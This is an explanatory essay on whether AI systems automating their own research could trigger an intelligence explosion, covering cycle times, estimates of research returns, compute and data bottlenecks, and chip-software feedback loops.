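| Speed compared with the start | Date reached with no minimum | Date reached with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
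| 8 times | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 3.75 years | 4 years |
| 32 times | 3.88 years | 4.5 years |
| 64 times | 3.94 years | 5 years |

The two histories are identical for the first three and a half years, so nobody could tell them apart during that time by the speed of the computers. At four years, when speed was supposed to become infinite, the computers with the six-month minimum are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles twice a year, which is ordinary exponential growth at four times the original rate.

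Ord considers a course like this quite plausible for AI. At first, people alone produce steady exponential progress. As machines take over more of the work, the cycles shorten and growth speeds up. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, and eventually capability levels off near a ceiling. That ceiling might be the greatest possible intelligence, or only the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it.

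### How long the cycles take today

Developers can improve an AI system in several ways at once, and the cycle times range from seconds to decades.

The quickest changes are to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides what happens with its answers. Ord puts the cycle at seconds, since a model can rewrite its own scaffold and start again at once. Checking that the new version is better takes longer, because the model has to work through enough tasks to show a difference. If each task takes an hour, so does the check. The greater obstacle is that the model itself hasn't changed. Ord expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to find some improvements and then run out.

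Further training of an existing model takes longer. After pretraining, the long run that gives a model most of its abilities, developers adjust the model with shorter runs on selected material or problems. A small adjustment can take hours and a large programme of practice can take weeks, though companies rarely publish the figures. In March 2025 Forethought described this stage as still far shorter than pretraining, but growing longer and more important for capabilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model this way, but say it is unclear how far that can go. More chips would help only up to a point, because if a model learns by attempting programming jobs that take it five hours, the result of each attempt is available only after those five hours.

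The largest full training runs take three months or more, but Forethought points out that developers partly choose the duration. They weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power and the chance that chips will soon be cheaper. During an intelligence explosion, models would go out of date so quickly that developers would have more reason to finish sooner. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run followed by a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. The developer could use part of the gain to cut the next run to about 20 days and the rest to give the model the equivalent of ten times as much training compute. Forethought argues that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, the length of runs could eventually approach zero, and the need to train new models would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

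This argument has a gap, because training runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero. Runs of 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.33 months, 1.25 months and so on never fall below one month. Even run times that do approach zero may shrink too slowly to produce an asymptote. Ord expects runs to reach a minimum length that no further ingenuity can reduce. One likely reason is that each adjustment to the model's internal numbers starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips can speed up an adjustment but can't carry out all of them at the same time. Nobody knows how long that minimum is, but if it is a few days, there is still room for a great deal of acceleration.

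A new chip takes longer, mainly because of its design. Designing a leading-edge chip now takes 18 to 36 months, but would take only 3 to 6 if Verkor's prediction is right. Manufacture is harder to speed up, because the fab builds a chip in layers and must finish each one before starting the next. Before the next cycle can begin, somebody also has to install the chips and train a new model on them. If manufacture and training take three months each, the cycle takes six months even if design and installation take no time. That minimum is fairly optimistic by present standards.

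A new factory takes even longer. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. It started its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, a year later and reached production at about the same time, although that plant makes less advanced chips. The difference suggests that construction times aren't fixed, and robots working around the clock might reduce them further. But a chip factory also has to wait for other factories to build its equipment, and its engineers then spend months adjusting that equipment until most of the chips work.

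New ways of printing chips take the longest to develop. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print very fine patterns. Researchers began experimenting with the method in the 1980s, and chip companies first used it in mass production around 2019. Ord estimates that designing a successor takes decades. AI could do much of the theory and simulation faster, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, find out what goes wrong and rebuild them.

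The speed of the fastest loop is a poor guide to the speed of the whole process, because each loop can use up the improvements within its reach. A better scaffold helps until the model becomes the limitation, and a better model may help only until the chips do. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, concentrate on software because developers can use an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, without the long delays of the hardware loop. The two views are compatible if software can improve a great deal on its own, which depends on returns to research and not on cycle times.

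### Fast growth without an asymptote

AI progress could be very fast even without an asymptote. Ord stresses that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into every year. He thinks this would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, because AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research or society's ability to respond. He also considers a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. By his formula, this pattern has no asymptote, though many people would take it for the start of a singularity. If it continued, the system would still become more than a thousand times as capable within a year.

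In the example with the six-month floor, computers that used to double in speed every two years end up doing so every six months. This compresses years of progress into months, which is just enough to meet the definition of an intelligence explosion, even though the computers' speed never becomes infinite.

The example may also understate the speed of progress, because it allows only one doubling per cycle. When the six-month floor takes effect, the machines are eight times as fast as at the start, so in six months they can do four years' worth of research, enough for two doublings. If the next generation could include all of it, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 8,192 times as fast after four and a half. The cycle after that would multiply their speed by a number with more than 600 digits, which is impossible. Physical limits or the increasing work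 needed for further improvements would slow progress long before then, but the six-month cycle alone would not prevent such growth.

One or two doublings per cycle seems closer to the truth, because engineers learn a lot from the machines they have built, including which of their ideas don't work. A design that assumes ten untested advances in a row will succeed will probably contain mistakes. Better simulation would let machines design further ahead, but how much further is an open question, and the answer may differ between software and chips, which are more expensive to test.

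In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord judged, for broader reasons, that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem doesn't establish this, since it shows only that the most extreme form of growth needs cycles that shrink towards zero. But it does make the length of the cycles worth measuring. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially for pretraining and for further training on problems with checkable answers. If those times fell from months to weeks, outsiders would have evidence that the process was speeding up, and if they stopped falling, evidence of how short a generation can get.

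## Whether improvements get harder to find

Chip companies now have to do far more research than they once did to progress at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, examines Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It calculates that sustaining this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The calculation is based on research spending, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, the increase covers equipment as well as people. The paper finds the same pattern in other fields, including agriculture and drug development. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first.

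This is still compatible with premise 4, that the gains from each generation outrun the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. On average, each doubling of transistors took about 15% more research than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, their capacity would have doubled each time while the work grew by only 15%, and progress would have sped up.

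In these figures, each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the result, so the returns to research, r, are about 5. Tom Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, the kind most used for AI. Forethought cites these estimates but warns that they may be somewhat too high.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about rising research costs. In its example, a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover its money and can't use the savings to fund faster and faster research. The essay suggests that it would be evidence against a takeoff if AI progress continues only because research budgets keep growing exponentially.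 That test is too strict, because growing budgets count against a takeoff only if they grow faster than the technology they pay for improves. Chips would fail the essay's test, since research spending on them grew exponentially for four decades, yet their returns were far above the level that a self-sustaining loop needs.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve its ability to think. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out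 if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and if they had all come out at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the reaction would sustain itself once his team had laid the 57th layer of bricks. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same calculation for a self-improving AI, but he hoped to at least see people work out whether its k was below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

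The case for a k below 1 comes from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. Suppose a system's improvement equals the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then produce a gain of about 14 units. If the system reinvests those 14 units, it has 1,000,014 units to work with, and its next gain is almost exactly the same. Under this assumption, millions of AI systems as capable as John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one such system, and the extra output might not justify the cost of their electricity.

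Yudkowsky attributed the middle position, a k slightly above 1, to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject in 2008, though he noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Replacing brains with silicon gives no reason to expect a different kind of growth. Any single AI could do only a tiny fraction of the world's computer science, so progress would depend on the whole economy and not on one machine improving itself. Hanson still expected growth to become much faster. In 1998 he had predicted that the world economy would eventually double in a month to a year, whereas it now takes two decades or more.

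Yudkowsky replied that the economic record comes from people who couldn't use their gains from farming, science and computers to add neurons or speed them up. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper. He also argued from evolution that better minds don't become exponentially harder to produce, because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

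The evolutionary argument is weak because it compares only two intervals in a single line of descent. Yudkowsky himself called this version "incredibly oversimplified", and a path that was easy for natural selection need not be easy for engineers. His objection to the economic record is stronger, because people produced that record with unchanged brains, so it can't show what happens when brains improve.

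The claim that no single AI would matter is also less convincing now, because one company can run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be enough to run about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this figure being ten times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes AI that works as well as a human expert and costs no more to run than present systems. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers a leading AI company employs today.

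### The growth model

Recent work replaces Yudkowsky's k with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI, it is:

(1/A)·dA/dt = δ·L^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of A. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

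The exponent λ (lambda) allows for wasted effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate or hinder one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A reduces the rate of progress by about a quarter.

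While people do the research, progress can continue at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, that number must grow by about 59% each time efficiency doubles. In general, each doubling of the workforce sustains λ/β doublings of efficiency, so r = λ/β, which is 1.5 in this example.

If AI does all the research, the workforce grows by itself. A company with a fixed amount of compute, C, can run twice as many AI researchers whenever software efficiency doubles, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives:

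(1/A)·dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds up. If λ is smaller (r below 1), each doubling takes longer than the last. If the two are equal (r equal to 1), growth is exponential. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ equals β but is 1.2 in the example instead of 1.5.

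With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two, and the ten together raise efficiency about a thousandfold in just under three years. The whole series would take less than four years, but Ord's theorem implies that no real process could complete it unless its cycles also shrank towards zero.

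With the two values reversed, r is 0.67 and progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The tenth doubling takes 21 months, and the same thousandfold improvement takes about ten years.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between them. If λ were 1.2 and β 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 24% less time than the last instead of 13%. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

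### Measuring the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. To measure efficiency, they usually work out how much less compute a newer program needs to match an older one's performance. Effort is harder to measure, so they count researchers or published papers.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for several kinds of software. The table gives the paper's 90% ranges and the central estimates that Forethought took from this line of research. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, and satisfiability programs check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

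| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability excludes values below 1, and satisfiability programs have little in common with language models. The best data come from computer chess, where the ratings of the program Stockfish record its progress over time. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess at about 0.83, which would mean a loop that slows down. They warned that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns in chess substantially. Even the chess result is only weak evidence that research effort caused the progress, because they could not correct for influences in the other direction, such as successful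 programs attracting more developers.

*GATE (2025)*, also by Erdil and colleagues, models how AI automation might affect the economy. Its starting value for r is 1.25, with λ set at 0.4 and the equivalent of β at 0.32, but it allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in β. If that means a range from 0.1 to 1, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.

Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, made three adjustments to the same estimates. They reasoned that better scaffolds, further training and faster-running models multiply the gains from better training methods, which might double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then halved it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute and the AI would have a fixed one. All three adjustments are judgements rather than measurements,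 and they matter more than the differences between the fields in the table. Halving the computer vision estimate, for example, takes it from 1.4 to 0.7.

An r of 0.7 could still bring rapid change for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, automation has already cut the time software takes to double in efficiency to one month. The next doublings take longer, at 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including better chips and larger budgets. In the example, though, the systems would already be good enough to do AI research by themselves.

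The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of papers with growth in efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

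The figure for language models is the most encouraging evidence so far for premise 4, because these are the systems most likely to do the research. But it is based on a single average rate of improvement, whereas chess has a record of ratings over time, and on the assumption that software progressed at a constant pace. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this method draws heavily on computer vision. Including more fields could raise or lower r, depending on how fast their research has grown.

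These results are also not independent of one another. Anson Ho is an author of both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, and Forethought builds on work from his organisation, Epoch AI, as do Chan and colleagues. The main reports agree partly because they share data.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to project how quickly progress would speed up. They averaged the exponents across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

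The weak point is the λ of 1.40. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill describe as unrealistic. They say that the data are too limited to estimate the exponents separately and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. But the timetable also depends on λ itself. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6. So even if r is right, the estimated time could easily be off by a factor of two.

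### Growing compute and the meaning of efficiency

The researchers in these data had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra compute, which would make r too high for a loop that runs on a fixed supply. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so its value partly depended on the growth of compute. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, which would not happen at a fixed scale.

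Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the two inputs, compute and staff, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models tripled. Compute took roughly two thirds of the company's research money, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. With these numbers, r is just under 1 before any correction for fixed compute.

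They then considered a loop in which only labour grows. If labour accounts for one third of research input, r falls to a third of its former value, so their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become about 0.4 to 0.6, too low for progress to speed up. Forethought corrected for the same problem by reducing r to about half. Neither reduction comes from an experiment, and the right size depends largely on whether tests of new ideas need more compute as models grow. Until someone settles that, premise 4 is plausible for software but far from established, and the historical estimates above 1 don't show that AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on the chips they already have.

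A itself presents a separate difficulty. The model requires an estimate of how many AI researchers a company can run, which depends on how efficiently a finished AI system runs. But existing estimates of r for AI research measure how efficiently developers can train one, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for the two kinds of efficiency. A company can use more efficient training to make a more capable system, but it then has to decide how many ordinary researchers that system is worth.

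Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not really of intelligence, because the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, arguing that infinitely many copies of it would probably change very little. Ord suggests that the explosion model may still work as a lower bound, because an AI that could also raise its intelligence would presumably choose the better mixture of adding researchers and making them cleverer.

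That is reasonable if the measured r is right, but the same change could also lower r. One brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't, so modest gains in intelligence might make a big difference. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so if intelligence is the output that matters, each doubling of research effort has produced less than it would seem from the efficiency figures.

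r must also fall, eventually to zero, as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, so a value measured today might no longer apply by the time AI takes over the research. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, while plenty of improvements remain.

### Millions of researchers at once

The standard model puts no upper limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones. Under the model, progress becomes about 250 times as fast, so a year's worth takes a day and a half. A large training run takes far longer than that. Economists developed the model for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and they haven't tested it on anything close to a ten-thousandfold increase in the workforce.

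In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) proposes that the missing limit is how well research can be done in parallel. Doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, but doubling a research team may not, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, carry them out together and combine the results. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

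In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use it all at once. If that ability improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than effort but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

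Trammell sees two main obstacles in AI research. Experiments, like training runs, contain steps that have to happen in order, no matter how many chips a company has. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work, which gets harder as the number of researchers grows.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and can read their code and records directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large improvement when machines replace human researchers, but it may happen only once. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though better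 training could eventually make them more varied.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than any difficulty in using them. He mainly objects to forecasts of when it will happen, because hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a short, fixed time. The time limit would help separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas gradually running out. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the useful size of a group can keep growing.

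## Limits set by experiments, data and factories

AI researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they try it, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about nine tenths of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only a tenth for the final training runs of its public models. Other estimates give similar proportions for Chinese companies. AI systems doing the research would need to run experiments too, so a company with unlimited researchers could still run short of computers. Premise 5, that no other input holds the process back, depends on how far clever researchers could get with the computers, data and factories they have.

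### A million researchers with one cluster

Suppose a company has a thousand researchers and a cluster of chips that can run 100 experiments a month. One experiment in twenty produces an improvement, so the company makes five improvements a month. It then replaces them with a million AI researchers, which run on separate chips, and keeps the same cluster for experiments.

If every idea needs a full-sized test, the extra researchers can help only by choosing better ideas. If half the tests now succeed, the company makes 50 improvements a month. If all 100 tests succeed, it makes 20 times as many improvements as at the start, and another million researchers would add nothing. The researchers could raise this limit without more chips if they found a way to learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, because the same cluster could then run 100,000 experiments a month.

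Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The usual formula for research effort, F, is:

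F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as L grows. F then approaches a limit that only more compute can raise.

The table applies the formula to a company with constant compute and gives the two inputs equal weight. The ceilings for elasticities up to 1 come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the other figures follow from the formula.

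| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Highest pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266 times | no ceiling |

A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and equipment. Researchers at Epoch AI used that figure to argue that a software loop would soon run short of compute, and Forethought calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times the present pace. But such studies often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold increase. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having cleverer ones. In a survey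 that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six times.

Running AI that does research would use chips that experiments also need. Cunningham and colleagues report that no data are available on the share of companies' research budgets spent on running such AI.

### What four companies' spending suggests

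Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used the same kind of growth equation as the estimates of r, with its exponents λ (for extra effort) and β (for ideas getting harder to find), but put F in place of labour alone. If AI can do all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity:

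- Above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must be larger than β. This is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fell by two thirds when they gave labour a weight of one third.
- Below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

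Researchers studied how four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, changed their mix of people and compute between 2014 and 2024 as prices changed. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on chip rental prices.

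In their first version, the raw amount of compute is what matters. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. Companies do this when compute can substitute for people, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments, which have to grow with the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment got more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on people, as they would if people could not replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that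 additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The same company and price data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version. Accounting for the size of training runs reversed the conclusion, which should not have happened if only raw compute mattered.

But the second version also has the more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run was the same every year, yet they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard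 to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in the same year, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be distorted.

The first version is also less solid than it looks. With data from 2020 onwards only, the elasticity falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, though an elasticity below 1 means complements rather than substitutes. The change might not matter much in practice, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 caps the pace at roughly 300 times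 the present one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with Cunningham, calls their findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

### Small experiments and large models

Small experiments can mislead researchers about how well an idea will work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8 times and 98 times. A company that tested its ideas only on small models would have greatly underestimated the progress and might have rejected some of the ideas that mattered most.

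Researchers can judge a method from a series of small tests instead of just one. They train models of increasing size, plot the models' errors against the compute used, and extend the curve. These curves, called scaling laws, are often smooth enough for useful predictions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final error of its GPT-4 model from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A series of tests also shows how a method's advantage changes with size. Chan and colleagues accept that people can already extrapolate from very small scales and think further research could plausibly improve the technique. Extrapolation works less well for an ability that appears suddenly, or for a method whose advantage shows only in models larger than any in the series.

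The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model allows for extrapolation from smaller experiments, but only at a fixed ratio. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest run is informative today, they assume that fraction will never change. A million AI researchers would presumably try to reduce it, and if they kept succeeding, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips.

Forethought also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell significantly. Software still kept improving. If the elasticity were zero, the growing number of researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. This is evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck, but a moderate one remains possible, since progress might have been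 faster with more compute.

More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for each experiment. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, the two inputs grow together and neither becomes scarce. An explosion then requires only that λ is larger than β, whatever the elasticity. This argument fails if each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, because greater efficiency then improves the experiments but doesn't increase their number.

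Forethought concludes that the elasticity in AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. One of its main reasons is that lower elasticities imply ceilings it finds implausible, a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (the amount of compute times the efficiency of the software) by at least 100,000 in under a year. It also says that the exact elasticity within this range makes little difference early on. That somewhat understates the difference, because in the table a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds progress up 10 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at 1.

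### Fields with quick checks and slow ones

Data present a similar problem, because a model can learn only from what somebody has written, measured or checked. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

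In code and mathematics, models' own checked attempts can replace some human data. How far this works elsewhere depends largely on how long a check takes. A test of a short program may take ten seconds, and a test on living cells two weeks. If a model has to learn over a hundred rounds, each building on the results of the last, the tests would take about 17 minutes for the program and nearly four years for the cells. Extra laboratories would allow more tests in each round but would not shorten the rounds. Physical tests are also more expensive, and repeating one may give a different result.

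A simulation can replace a slow check with a quick one if it is accurate enough. Chip designers can simulate a circuit long before a factory makes it, which is one reason AI agents could make so much progress on processor cores. Biologists have nothing comparable for a whole human body. AI might help them build better simulations, but it would need measurements from the slow experiments.

AI research is closer to coding than to biology, because agents can change a program, run it and see whether it trains a better model. The loop could therefore continue in AI research while a shortage of data held back other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with designing algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving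 as much at medicine or management. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models make better use of the data they have. If so, the loop would itself ease the shortage of data.

Even inside AI research, some improvements are much easier to check than others. Programmers can measure within minutes whether new code makes a finished model run faster on the same chips, but they may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new network design is better at full size. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with the first kind of work, and they show why this could make growth speed up and then stall. As under Amdahl's law, the part that AI doesn't improve limits the overall gain. If two processes each use half of a company's compute, making one of them ten times as efficient gives an overall gain of only about 1.8 times, and improving that process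 further can't take the gain past 2. Some kinds of improvement also have a natural ceiling. If a piece of code already gets half the theoretical maximum out of a chip, its speed on that chip can at most double.

### When chips and software improve each other

AI can also help design and manufacture chips, whereas the argument about bottlenecks takes the supply of chips as fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. In their model, growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, which can happen even when no single field could produce explosive growth by itself.

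Suppose making software 10% better raises the amount of software progress per year by only 7%, because there are more AI researchers but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Since 7% is less than 10%, software improves by a smaller percentage each year and the feedback loop weakens. Suppose chips behave the same way.

Suppose chips and software also speed up each other's progress. Making chips 10% better raises yearly software progress by 4%, because researchers can run more experiments, and making software 10% better raises yearly chip progress by 4%, because AI does more of the design work. When both have improved by 10%, the yearly progress of each has risen by about 11%. Because this is more than 10%, their percentage growth rates rise, and chips and software explode together although neither would have alone. If each raised the other's progress by only 2%, the total would be about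 9%, and both growth rates would fall.

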